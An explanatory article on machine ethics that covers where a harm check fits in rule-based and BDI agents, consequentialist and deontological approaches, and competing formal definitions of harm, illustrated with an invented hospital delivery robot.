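# Refusing or aborting actions that a rule-based system predicts will harm a person, and finding alternative rules

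## How a rule-based agent chooses an action, and where a harm check fits

A rule-based agent is a computer program, sometimes in control of a robot, that chooses its actions by matching if-then rules against its current information about the world. Programmers have used such rules for decades in medical, financial and engineering software, and psychologists have used them to model human thinking. In the basic design, the program carries out a rule's action when the rule's conditions hold and no competing rule takes precedence. It does not predict how the action will affect people nearby.

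Before the agent acts, a harm check predicts the action's outcome and tests it for harm to a person. If the check finds harm, it vetoes the action. The agent may then try a fallback rule, which is another rule that serves the same goal or a weaker one. Or it may abort and explain why. Aborting means giving up the task or stopping an action already under way.

Harm checks belong mainly to machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act acceptably towards people. Much of the debate concerns what counts as harm and how well a machine can predict it. The position of the check inside the agent also matters, because it determines how many predictions the agent must make and which alternatives remain after the check rejects an action.

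### Rules, working memory and the conflict set

A production system is the classic kind of rule-based program. It stores its rules separately from its current facts, which it keeps in working memory. *OPS5 User's Manual* (Forgy, 1981) describes the cycle for OPS5, a production-system language from Carnegie Mellon University. The interpreter, the program that runs the rules, first compares every rule's conditions with the facts in working memory. All the rules whose conditions hold form the conflict set. The interpreter selects one of them, carries out its actions, and repeats the cycle with the updated facts.

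Each member of an OPS5 conflict set pairs a rule with the facts that satisfied it. If two wards need medicine, a rule for taking medicine to any ward that needs it enters the set twice. The harm check should therefore veto a pair rather than the whole rule, because the trip to one ward may be harmless while the trip to the other is not.

Choosing among the members is called conflict resolution, and OPS5's default method, LEX, does it in four steps:

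1. Discard every pair that has already fired, so that the program does not repeat one action on the same facts forever.
2. Prefer the pair that matches the newest facts.
3. If a tie remains, prefer the rule with the most tests in its conditions, on the theory that a more specific rule is more likely to suit the case.
4. If a tie still remains, pick arbitrarily.

A variant, MEA, first compares the facts that matched each rule's opening condition, which keeps the program on its current task. Brachman and Levesque (2005) describe a simpler scheme, which takes the first applicable rule in the order the rules were written. In another simpler scheme, the rule engine documented by LispWorks can discard all applicable rules below the highest numerical priority before it considers recency.

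None of these criteria depends on what happens after the rule fires. In *Computational Logic and Human Thinking*, the logician Robert Kowalski (2010) compares production systems with other ways to evaluate actions. Decision theory weighs consequences but ignores the motive for acting. Classical planning starts from the motive and commonly ignores side effects. On his account, production systems explicitly weigh neither motives nor consequences, because the designer has already compiled both into the rules and their priorities.

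### A delivery robot

Consider a hospital robot that must deliver medicine to a ward while a patient with a walking frame crosses the main corridor. The robot is invented, and any figures attached to it are illustrative. It has four rules:

- **R1:** take the main corridor at normal speed.
- **R2:** take the main corridor slowly.
- **R3:** take the longer service corridor.
- **R4:** wait and call staff.

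The medicine is on board and both corridors are open, so the conditions of all four rules hold and all four enter the conflict set. The robot's ordinary priority is R1, R2, R3, R4, so without a harm check it fires R1 and sets off down the main corridor at normal speed. Its working memory may well contain the fact that someone is in the corridor, but no condition in R1 refers to that fact.

The designers could add the missing condition to R1. Kowalski illustrates this approach with an imaginary wood louse that has to eat, rest, mate and run from attackers. To avoid conflicts between the louse's eight rules, its designer builds the priorities into their conditions and ends up with nine rules, eight of which include the condition that the louse is not under attack. A hospital robot would need similar conditions about patients, visitors and open doors in every rule that moves it. A harm check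 keeps that knowledge in one place, but the robot then has to predict the results of its actions.

Changing the tie-breaker would not reliably prevent harm either. If R2 had a condition about someone being in the corridor, LEX would rightly favour it over R1, but only because the sighting of the patient is the newest fact in memory. A newer message about a parcel at reception could just as easily send the robot on another errand at full speed.

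### Plans in a BDI agent

Many agents choose whole plans, whereas a production system chooses single rules. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent starts with beliefs about the world and desires, which are the goals it might pursue. It selects some of these as intentions, the goals it will pursue now, and then finds a plan for them. The plan usually comes from a library that programmers wrote in advance, where each entry specifies its goal and the circumstances in which it applies. If several plans fit, the agent needs a way to choose among them, much as OPS5 does with rules.

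For the delivery robot, R1, R2 and R3 would be three plans for getting the medicine to the ward. R4 serves the weaker goal of making sure somebody knows the medicine is waiting.

BDI agents also carry out plans over time. *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence*, a set of university course notes, gives the basic loop in pseudocode: the agent takes the first action off the plan, executes it, and repeats until the plan is empty. The notes show the loop's weakness with a fox that praises a crow so that it will sing and drop its cheese. A fox running the basic loop would try to pick up the cheese whether or not the crow had dropped it. The harm check has the same problem. A robot that approves a plan at the pharmacy door is predicting conditions in a corridor it will enter later, and the patient may have moved by then.

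### Kowalski's agent cycle

Kowalski's own design keeps the loop of observing, thinking, deciding and acting, but expands the thinking stage. The agent holds standing conditional goals, such as getting help if there is an emergency. When an observation meets the condition, the agent derives a definite goal and reasons backwards from it to actions that would achieve it. It then reasons forwards from each candidate action to infer what would happen if it performed that action. It decides only after this reasoning, and can weigh the probability and value of each consequence if it has the knowledge and time.

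The same mechanism handles prohibitions, which Kowalski treats as conditional goals whose conclusion is "false". A ban on stealing becomes "if you steal then false". For the robot, the equivalent would be "if I perform an action and the action harms a person, then false".

To check R1, the robot supposes that it takes the main corridor at normal speed. This meets one condition of the prohibition, so the robot looks among its beliefs for the other, that the action harms a person. If its beliefs about the patient's path and its own stopping distance imply a collision, both conditions hold and it derives "false". The prohibition is a goal that the robot must keep true, and a conditional with a false conclusion is true only if at least one of its conditions fails, so the robot drops R1.

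In logic, a contradiction like this could be resolved by rejecting any of the beliefs that led to it, so a robot might restore consistency by deciding that there is no patient. Kowalski prevents this by allowing only the candidate action to be rejected, and any workable harm check needs the same restriction.

He also gives a cruder version, an ordinary rule that refuses a request if the action harms another person. In a production system, this refusal rule competes with the other rules in the conflict set, and a rule that matches newer facts or has more conditions can be chosen over it. A prohibition avoids this by removing the action before the system selects a rule.

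Blackson (2019), in *Prohibitions in Machines Ethics*, describes a "public safety machine" on a bridge above a runaway trolley that threatens five people. Its two candidate plans are to ignore the danger or to throw a bystander onto the track to stop the trolley. Reasoning forwards from the second plan, the machine concludes that it would kill an innocent human. This triggers the prohibition, so it is left with ignoring the danger. The check works as designed, but the prohibition covers only killing by the machine itself, and five people are still on the track, so passing the check means only that an action breaks no prohibition the designers wrote.

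Speed is a further difficulty because tracing everything an action causes may take an unlimited number of inferences. Kowalski proposes that a constraint on killing should cover only deaths that an action initiates in one step, because constraints have to work for agents short of time and knowledge. For the robot, a one-step constraint would detect a collision but would probably miss the patient who hurries out of the way, catches the frame on a door and falls. Kowalski also allows that an agent might have time to form a plan but not to apply the constraint to it. In a machine, the designer can prevent that by making the decision stage wait for the check to finish.

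### Three places for the check

The agent can check for harm at three points in the rule cycle: before conflict resolution, between conflict resolution and action, and during the action. The check's position in the cycle determines how much computation it needs, measured here in predictions. Each prediction works out the outcome of one action, and *n* is the size of the conflict set.

The agent can filter the whole conflict set by predicting the outcome of every member, removing the harmful ones, and letting conflict resolution choose among the rest. This takes *n* predictions in every cycle (four for the robot), even when the top-ranked rule is harmless. But a veto causes no further delay. If R1 fails the check, the robot has already checked R2, R3 and R4, so it can take the highest-ranked survivor immediately. Kowalski's cycle works in roughly this way, since the agent infers the consequences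 of its candidate actions before it decides between them.

The harm filter must run before any other pruning. In the LispWorks engine, a strategy that begins with priority discards every rule below the top rank. A filter placed after that step would receive only R1, and if it vetoed R1, there would be no rule left to fire.

Even a well-placed filter can remove every candidate. OPS5 offers little help then, because its interpreter stops when no rule's conditions hold and selects nothing when every match has already fired. Soar, a rule-based architecture for modelling cognition, treats a failure to choose as a new problem. As *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes, it creates a substate that records the type of failure, then selects and applies operators (its units of action) there until it has resolved the failure. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*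 (2026) includes a rejection among the triggers for this process, so a veto could in principle start it. The delivery robot can fall back on R4 and wait, though waiting also has consequences if the medicine is urgent.

An agent that tests only the chosen rule settles the tie first and then checks the winner. If the winner fails, the agent tests the next candidate, so the number of predictions equals the rank of the first rule that passes. The robot needs one prediction if R1 is harmless, three if R1 and R2 fail and R3 passes, and four at worst. If each of *n* rules passes independently with probability *q*, the average number of predictions is (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*) / *q*. With ten rules and a 90% pass rate, the average is about 1.1, compared with ten for the full filter. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because R1 and R2 share a corridor and whatever rules out one may well rule out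 the other.

Kowalski (2011) points to a similar arrangement in human thinking. He quotes the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick, who describe an intuitive level that proposes answers and a deliberative level that "may endorse, correct, or override" them.

After a veto, the agent still has the other candidates, but it has not yet checked them, and it must remember the veto. Unmodified OPS5 would not remember it, because it discards only pairs that have already fired, and a vetoed pair never fired. If no fact has changed, R1 wins the next cycle too, and the robot proposes and vetoes it indefinitely. With the check in this position, the agent also takes the first acceptable rule, so the robot would take R2 without finding out that R3 was safer.

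With monitoring during execution, the agent starts the action and keeps predicting whether it will harm someone while it runs. The number of predictions depends on how long the action lasts and how often the agent checks, so a forty-second action checked twice a second needs eighty. Each prediction covers a shorter period and uses fresher observations than a single forecast made at the start, so it should be more reliable.

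The fallback position is the weakest of the three because the agent has already changed the situation. A robot halfway down the main corridor can switch from R1 to R2 by slowing down, but to switch to R3 it may have to reverse past the patient. It has to match its rules again from where it is now, and stopping may block the patient's way. Lisp versions of OPS5 have a command that restores the program to an earlier state, up to 32 cycles back, but restoring the program does not move a robot out of a patient's path.

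Monitoring is therefore useful in addition to a check before the action, but it is a poor substitute for one. The robot's first prediction depends on a guess about how fast the patient will walk. If the patient stops in the middle of the corridor to rest, only a check that is still running will detect this.

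## Judging an action by its predicted outcome

Consequentialist theories of ethics judge actions by their outcomes. Deontological theories judge the action itself, for example by whether it breaks a promise or a rule against lying, whatever the results. A harm check predicts outcomes, as consequentialism requires, but uses the predictions to forbid actions, as a deontological rule would, rather than to find the best one.

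### What a consequentialist robot needs

Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, gave an early outline of a robot that reasons from consequences. James Gips was a computer scientist at Boston College, and his paper, originally a workshop talk, appeared in print in 1995. He defines the best action as the one that results in the best situation in the future. To find it, he suggests, a robot would need to:

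1. describe the current state of the world;
2. list the actions open to it;
3. predict what each action would lead to;
4. judge how good each result would be.

The delivery robot can already do the first two, using its working memory and conflict set. The harm check has to add prediction and evaluation. Gips acknowledges that prediction is extremely difficult to program, but he treats evaluation as the ethical part of the design.

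The usual evaluation, he explains, is a weighted sum over everyone in the resulting situation:

Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the amount of pleasure, happiness or other good for person *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight the evaluator gives that person. The robot would calculate the sum for each action and choose the one with the highest sum.

Different weights correspond to different moral outlooks. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. A universalist weights everyone equally, which is the utilitarian ideal. An egoist delivery robot would slow down for the patient only if a collision might damage the robot. Gips suspects that most people give more weight to those they know better, and a hospital could similarly have its robot give patients more weight than visitors.

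Gips reports this scheme without adopting it, and he calls his paper speculative. He sees a "tremendous problem of measurement" in *pᵢ*, because nobody knows how to predict people's well-being in a form that can be added up, or even compared between people. He also asks who counts as a person.

Gips thinks deontological theories seem to offer more hope. His candidate for a robot is the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of ten moral rules, which begins with "don't kill" and "don't cause pain". These rules can conflict, as when a robot makes a promise and then realises that keeping it would cause someone pain. Gert would allow breaking a rule if an impartial rational person could advocate publicly allowing it. Gips considers this standard reasonable but hard to implement.

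A robot that follows Gert's list also has to predict outcomes. It can tell that it is about to break a promise by checking what it promised, but to tell that it is about to cause pain, it has to work out what its action will do.

### Why a veto differs from maximising

Suppose R1 would bring pain relief sooner to five patients on the ward, which is worth 3 units of well-being to each, but would knock over the patient in the corridor, who would lose 8. With equal weights, the sum is 5 × 3 − 8 = +7. If R2, R3 and R4 all score below 7, a robot that maximises the sum takes R1. A robot with a harm check vetoes R1 however large the sum is, because R1 would injure somebody.

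Let *pᵢ(a)* be the predicted change in person *i*'s well-being if action *a* is taken. A maximiser picks the action with the largest Σ *wᵢpᵢ(a)*, where *wᵢ* is the weight given to person *i*. A veto permits *a* only if *pᵢ(a)* ≥ −*h* for every person *i*, where *h* is the largest loss that the designers do not count as harm. Under the veto, gains to other people cannot compensate for a loss greater than *h*.

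The veto also leaves more undecided, because it passes every rule that hurts nobody, however much or little good the rule does. R4, for example, passes if waiting for staff makes nobody better or worse off. The system then needs another way to choose among the rules that pass, and the delivery robot uses its ordinary priority order.

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) formalizes the difference with three tests that can be applied to the same plan. A plan fails the deontological test if it contains an inherently bad action. It passes the utilitarian test only if no reachable state of the world is better than the plan's final state. It fails the do-no-harm test if it causes a bad outcome. Driving along a corridor is not inherently bad, so R1 passes the deontological test. If +7 is the best result available, R1 also passes the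 utilitarian test and fails only the do-no-harm test, which is the closest of the three to a harm check.

### Evidence from prediction, form from prohibition

A harm check therefore combines a prohibition with predictions about outcomes. In a prohibition of Kowalski's kind, the designers fix the rule in advance, and the robot has to predict whether the action harms a person. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) uses the term "hybrid" for theories that combine consequentialism with deontology in some way like this.

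Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a similar division of labour for AI systems in general. An ethical principle produces a "test proposition", which must be true for the action to be ethical, and observation shows whether it is true. Their example is an ambulance that uses its siren whenever the siren would save time. The principle requires that the siren would still save time if every ambulance did this on every trip. That depends on how other drivers would react, which is a factual question.

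The design separates facts about what people do from rules about what anyone ought to do, because the facts alone cannot establish the rules. A delivery robot that learned how to behave from porters who rush past patients would learn to rush past patients too. Under this design, the robot could still learn from the porters how patients move, but the ban on hurting patients would come from a separate source.

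A utilitarian could accept the same check for a different reason. Gips mentions the claim that moral rules are shortcuts for utilitarian calculations. On that view, a flat ban on injuring people makes sense because robots estimate benefits badly, and a robot that acted on its own estimates would do more harm than one that followed the ban. A deontologist would keep the ban even for a robot with perfect predictions, while a utilitarian would lift it once the benefits were large and certain enough.

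A system can also use utility to rank the actions that remain after the veto. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) do this for software that learns by trial and error. The agent maximises the utility of its mission, such as getting somewhere quickly, subject to a constraint written in a logic of obligation. *Bounded Morality* (2026) points out that hard constraints reduce computation by leaving the agent fewer actions to search. But checking the constraints takes more computation as they cover more people and longer periods, and they can leave few or no permitted actions.

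Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, tested the mixture in a simulation. A rescue vehicle has to fetch one assigned victim on a grid that contains four others and several hazard zones, and a norm forbids it to enter the zones. The utilitarian agent treats hazard exposure as a cost, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. The combined agent makes a detour for another victim only if the norm allows it and utility would rise. A "dutiful" agent adds a third condition, that it can still reach the assigned victim in time. Each agent ran through the same 1,000 random scenarios. These are the results when crossing a hazard zone took no extra time:

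| Agent | Stops for other victims | Obeys the hazard norm | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81.1% |
| Combined | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes, if the assigned rescue stays feasible | Yes | 81.1% |

The amoral and deontic agents differ only in whether they obey the norm, and obeying it reduced rescues by nearly one in five assigned victims. Part of that loss may come from clumsy avoidance, because the deontic agent replaces one step at a time and never plans a new route. When each hazard cell added five units of time, the result reversed, with the deontic agent rescuing 81.3% of assigned victims and the amoral agent 72.6%.

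The combined agent's 50.7% suggests that a veto and a utility score are not enough. The agent broke no norms but still abandoned its assigned victim about half the time, because neither component gave special weight to the job the agent had accepted. The dutiful agent did better on that job and also rescued more people overall, averaging 1.54 per scenario against 1.36. However, the experiment uses a toy domain, and its norm bans entering dangerous ground rather than injuring a person. It therefore tests the structure of the decision and provides little evidence about how well a robot could predict harm.

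### Justice to the person harmed

A common objection to utilitarianism is that it can favor raising total well-being by making one person worse off. The patient in the corridor bears the whole burden of the ward's pain relief and gets no benefit from it. One response Gips mentions is to give more weight to people who are currently less well-off or less happy.

Giving the frail patient extra weight protects them only if the ward is small enough. If the frail patient has a weight of 2 and everyone on the ward has a weight of 1, R1 scores 15 − 16 = −1, so the robot waits. With a sixth patient on the ward, the score rises to 18 − 16 = +2. With *n* patients on the ward and a weight of *w* for the person in the corridor, the score is 3*n* − 8*w*, so any fixed weight fails once *n* is large enough. Weighting would also give a healthy visitor in the corridor less protection than the patients on the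 ward, because the visitor is better off.

A veto protects the patient and the visitor equally, however many people are waiting upstairs. But the people upstairs also have a claim to justice, and a check that covers only what the robot does to people in its path ignores them. Blackson's trolley machine had the same defect. If a late delivery would seriously harm someone on the ward, the check has to count that harm too. Every rule may then turn out to harm somebody, and the robot would also need a way to rank the harms before it could choose a rule.

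### Anderson and Anderson's competing duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, build on W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Preventing harm, doing good and respecting a person's autonomy are all such duties, and an agent has to judge which is strongest in each case. The Andersons reject both judging actions by a single sum and relying on a single absolute prohibition.

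Ross left that judgement to intuition. Anderson and Anderson (2015) try to extract a rule from such judgements in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*. They describe each action by a list of integers, one per duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Ethicists say which of two actions is preferable in each of a set of cases, and a program called GenEth looks for a general principle that fits all their answers.

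In one case, a car can take control from its driver, who has not begun to brake for a person in the road. Taking control scores +1 for preventing imminent harm and −1 for the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver in charge scores the reverse. Taking control is the ethically preferable action. From six cases involving this car, the program derived a principle with several clauses, and an action is preferable if it satisfies any one of them. One clause requires only that the action score at least 1 point higher than the alternative on preventing imminent harm.

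That clause resembles a harm veto, since no loss of autonomy can outweigh it. But under another clause, an advantage of at least 1 in staying in lane is also enough to make an action preferable. If a car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, swerving is preferable under the harm clause and staying in lane is preferable under the lane clause, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle derived from so few cases will not cover everything. A seventh case would probably fix this conflict, but a programmer who wrote a prohibition on injuring people would not have needed that case.

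In a test of GenEth's principles, five ethicists each answered 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and patients who refuse treatment. They agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the system, so the result is better evidence that ethicists share these judgements than that the principles work in new situations.

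Anderson and Anderson also argue against relying on vetoes. They say ethical behaviour includes helping people, so a principle should select the best action and not merely rule out unacceptable ones. In their eldercare robot scenario, a resident in distress asks for a nurse, and the robot interrupts its rounds to find one. A harm check on R1 would never make the delivery robot fetch help for a patient who had already fallen.

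A veto does have limits, but an agent can have rules for helping people and still check every rule for harm. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) goes further and lets the evaluating component enforce behaviours as well as prevent them.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* offers a consequentialist reply to the duty approach. It argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have just one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means reaching a level that is good enough. The machine would no longer have to achieve the best total, but R1 would still be acceptable if +7 was good enough.

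### Hooker and Kim's case for deontology

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to using ethicists' intuitions as data at all, citing evidence that they are no more reliable than anyone else's. Anderson and Anderson say machines should not decide cases on which ethicists disagree, but Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to choose, and that declining to choose is also a choice.

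Hooker and Kim also criticize the scoring of duties. Suppose a company could give false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison, and doing so would please 10,000 shareholders by one unit each. To rule this out, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001. With only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why her autonomy should be worth more when more people would gain from violating it.

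The same arithmetic rules out a fixed weight for the patient in the corridor and any other method that adds duties together. It is less clearly a problem for the driving principle, which compares duties one at a time instead of adding them, so a clause that put autonomy first would protect the manager however many shareholders there were.

Hooker and Kim's own approach starts from the idea that people act for reasons, so an action has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". This suits a rule-based agent, whose rules already have that form. They apply three tests to each rule. The reasons for the action must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. The action must not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. And it must produce at least as much utility as any available alternative that passes the first two tests, so they too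 maximise utility only after ruling out prohibited actions.

A shoplifter who steals a watch because he can get away with it fails the universal test. If everyone stole under those conditions, the shop would lock up its watches and he could no longer get away with it. R1 passes the test, because every robot in the hospital could drive at normal speed and the medicine would still arrive. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) describes a related gap in one standard logical reading of Kant's test, which cannot handle murder because killing does not depend on any convention that universal killing would destroy. In Hooker and Kim's system, the test of interference has to rule out such harmful actions, which it can do because a serious injury disrupts almost anything a person plans to do.

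The test of interference is a poor guide to risk, though. Kim and colleagues apply it to a driver who can brake for a pedestrian but has another car close behind. Braking passes the test because the driver can rationally believe that a rear-end collision might not happen, even if avoiding one is improbable. By the same reasoning, R1 would pass if the patient could conceivably step aside in time, but a harm check needs an estimate of how likely that is.

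Hooker and Kim's best argument is that a machine can explain an action by citing the rule behind it and the reasons in that rule. "A patient was in the corridor and I would have hit her" is more useful to a nurse than "R1 scored +7 and R3 scored +5". But Anderson and Anderson claim much the same benefit for their principles, because a robot can cite the deciding clause and the cases behind it, so the advantage belongs to explicit rules in general. A utilitarian robot that had to list who gained and who lost could also explain its actions intelligibly, though the patient might not accept the explanation.

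Deontology doesn't remove human judgement from the design either. Hooker and Kim accept that programmers still have to supply the facts and identify the real reasons behind each rule, and the result depends on how the programmer describes those reasons. In their example, an ambulance driver uses the siren because he is late to meet his boss. He might pass the universal test, since that situation is rare, but he fails if his real reason is that punctuality matters to him.

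### Winfield's reply

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, defends the consequentialist approach on practical grounds in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). His robots use a consequence engine, a component that simulates each candidate action and scores the outcomes. He writes that consequences "can be estimated", but that it is much harder to think how to build a robot with deontic or virtue ethics.

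He takes his moral justification from the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who argues that consequences must matter at least somewhat in any plausible moral theory, even if other things matter too. A robot that estimates consequences can therefore take one kind of moral consideration into account, which is a much weaker claim than saying it chooses the right action all things considered.

Estimating outcomes resolves only part of Gips's worry. A simulator can predict where the patient will be in four seconds and whether the delivery robot will collide with her. It cannot calculate how much happiness she would lose by falling, or how that loss compares with an hour of pain on the ward. The robot would need those numbers to maximise happiness, but mostly not to veto an action. For a veto, it has to establish that one person would be hurt, without weighing her injury against anyone else's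 relief, and a predicted collision may be enough for that.

Winfield also draws too sharp a contrast with deontic robots, because a consequence engine can be used to enforce a prohibition just as well as to add up harms and benefits. His own robot follows hard-coded rules for minimising harm, but somebody still has to decide whether a fright, a near miss or a ten-minute wait for pain relief counts as harm.

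## Deciding what counts as harm and how much risk to accept

Under most definitions, an action harms a person if it leaves them worse off than some baseline. Changing the baseline can change whether an action counts as harm. Designers also have to decide how much risk to accept, because almost any movement near people could hurt somebody.

### Three possible baselines

The simplest baseline is the person's state before the act. By this measure, a patient who was standing in the corridor and is now on the floor is worse off. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni use a similar baseline in a constraint that forbids only new violations. The earlier-state baseline is easy to apply because the robot already has that state in its working memory, but it cannot separate what the robot caused from what would have happened anyway. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson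 (2022) make this objection to a related account, on which people suffer harm when they lose some quantity of a basic good, because it cannot distinguish a death caused by a doctor from one caused by disease.

Another baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. With this baseline, the robot isn't blamed for events it had no part in, but doing nothing is harmless by definition. The designer can also compare the action with a different one, such as R3. The table is based on the assumption that R3 would have delivered the medicine safely and on time.

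| What happens | Compared with the state before | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 knocks the patient down | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| An exhausted patient falls as the robot passes, and would have fallen anyway | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| The robot stays put, and a patient on the ward remains in the same pain | No harm | No harm | Harm |

The missed dose counts as a harm only in the comparison with R3. But if designers always compare an action with the best alternative, anything short of the best counts as a harm. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a man who thinks about giving a friend some golf clubs and then keeps them. The friend is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, yet few people would say that he was harmed.

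### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues avoid this result by having the designer name a default action for the comparison, such as doing nothing, giving a placebo or following clinical guidelines. If nobody owes the friend golf clubs, the default is to keep them, so keeping them does no harm.

The expected harm of an action *a* is then

E[max(0, *U*(*ā*) − *U*(*a*))]

where *U*(*a*) is how well off the person would be after *a*, and *U*(*ā*) is how well off the same person would be after the default action *ā*. The "max" turns every gain into a zero, so one patient's recovery cannot cancel another's death.

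Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is the same, but they say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

With no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because every patient who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without treatment. If natural recovery and the fatal reaction are independent, this happens to 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of patients. Treatment 2 also saves 40% of patients who would otherwise have died, while Treatment 1 saves 30%, so both raise survival by 30 percentage points. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has no reason to prefer either.

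To break the tie, Richens and colleagues subtract *λ* times the harm from the utility, where *λ* is the agent's "harm aversion". Any positive *λ* makes Treatment 1 the better choice. This adjustment can reduce harm with little loss of benefit. In a model of the drug aripiprazole built from trial data, a lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the treatment's effect by only 2%.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actual outcomes will recommend needlessly harmful actions after at least one possible change in the environment. The proof does not establish how often an agent would encounter such a change.

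### Harm compared with a default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. This is the level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect in the situation. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome leaves the person below the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

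The friend without golf clubs is not below his default, so he has suffered no harm. But if a professional golfer has bought his caddy new clubs every season for years, the caddy can expect them, and the golfer harms him by stopping.

In their example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car in its path. It will hit that car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take control. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence instead, injuring Bob. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

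If the default is for Bob to be unhurt, his outcome of 0.5 is below it. The second condition is harder to apply, because Bob would have been worse off without the swerve. Beckers and colleagues use a test of causation that can hold some facts as they actually were, such as the fact that Bob's car never hit the stationary car. If that fact is held fixed and the swerve is removed, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve caused his injury and therefore harmed him.

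They then define strict harm, which also requires that the outcome be no better than what the alternative would actually have led to. The swerve fails this condition because doing nothing would have led to a worse outcome, with a value of 0. A harm check should use strict harm here, or it would block the action that saved Bob from a worse crash.

Whether an action is strictly harmful depends on which alternatives the model includes, though. Bob says he could have steered around the other car if the system had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert Bob" to the options makes the swerve strictly harmful. A rule-based agent's options are the rules in its conflict set, so a rule can look better because its designers didn't write a safer one.

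*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with verified safety properties, also suggests this kind of definition as a starting point for a safety specification that developers could check against a model of the world.

### The dispute over defaults

Beckers and colleagues object that, on Richens and colleagues' account of harm, the default action can never be harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction much worse than the original illness. If the guideline treatment is the default, then on this account the doctor has done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that "no treatment" is the natural default here.

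In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern point out that this default also has a problem, because a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody. An agent that only minimised harm would leave patients untreated rather than give them Treatment 2, even though the treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%. This problem is less serious for Richens and colleagues' method, which balances harm against utility. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1*λ* and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent treats patients unless *λ* is above 3. But a veto does not count benefits, so if the delivery robot's default were to stay in the pharmacy, it could pass every check by never leaving.

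Beckers and colleagues prefer to make a cure the default and compare all the options at once. Under this method, Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die after it and Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them. Richens and colleagues reply that Treatment 1 is less effective for that 16%, not harmful to them. They add that the method compares each patient's treatment with the best one for that patient, which a doctor may be unable to identify beforehand. A robot can have the same problem when it must choose a rule before it knows which way the patient will step.

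A default level of well-being is still the more convenient choice for the delivery robot, because it can differ from person to person. For example, the patient in the corridor can expect not to fall, and the one on the ward to get medicine on time.

A later reply, also called *Counterfactual Harm*, raises a different problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three ways to deal with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill:

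| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

Latent tuberculosis ranks above both resistant forms and below a cure. Strong antibiotics make at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics make at most half worse off than strong ones would. A doctor who accepts any change that helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics make at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would.

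The problem arises because the baseline changes with each comparison and the method counts how many patients do worse but not how much worse they do. A robot that compared R2 with R1 and then R3 with R2 could make the same mistake. If it measured every rule against one fixed default, each rule would have a single harm score and the ranking could not be circular. Sawant and Stensrud instead recommend comparing average utilities, which also gives a consistent ranking but cannot distinguish Richens and colleagues' two treatments.

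The designers should also set the default before they see the results. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of AI agents, writes a safe default into the contract so that the operator cannot choose a more favorable baseline after seeing the price.

### Harm by inaction

Under both formal accounts, an agent can cause harm by doing nothing. Richens and colleagues compare a bystander with a doctor, neither of whom treats a patient who then dies. The bystander has no duty of care, so the default is no treatment and the harm is zero. The doctor's guidelines require Treatment 1, so that is the default. In this example, 30% of patients (0.5 × 0.6) die because the doctor doesn't give it.

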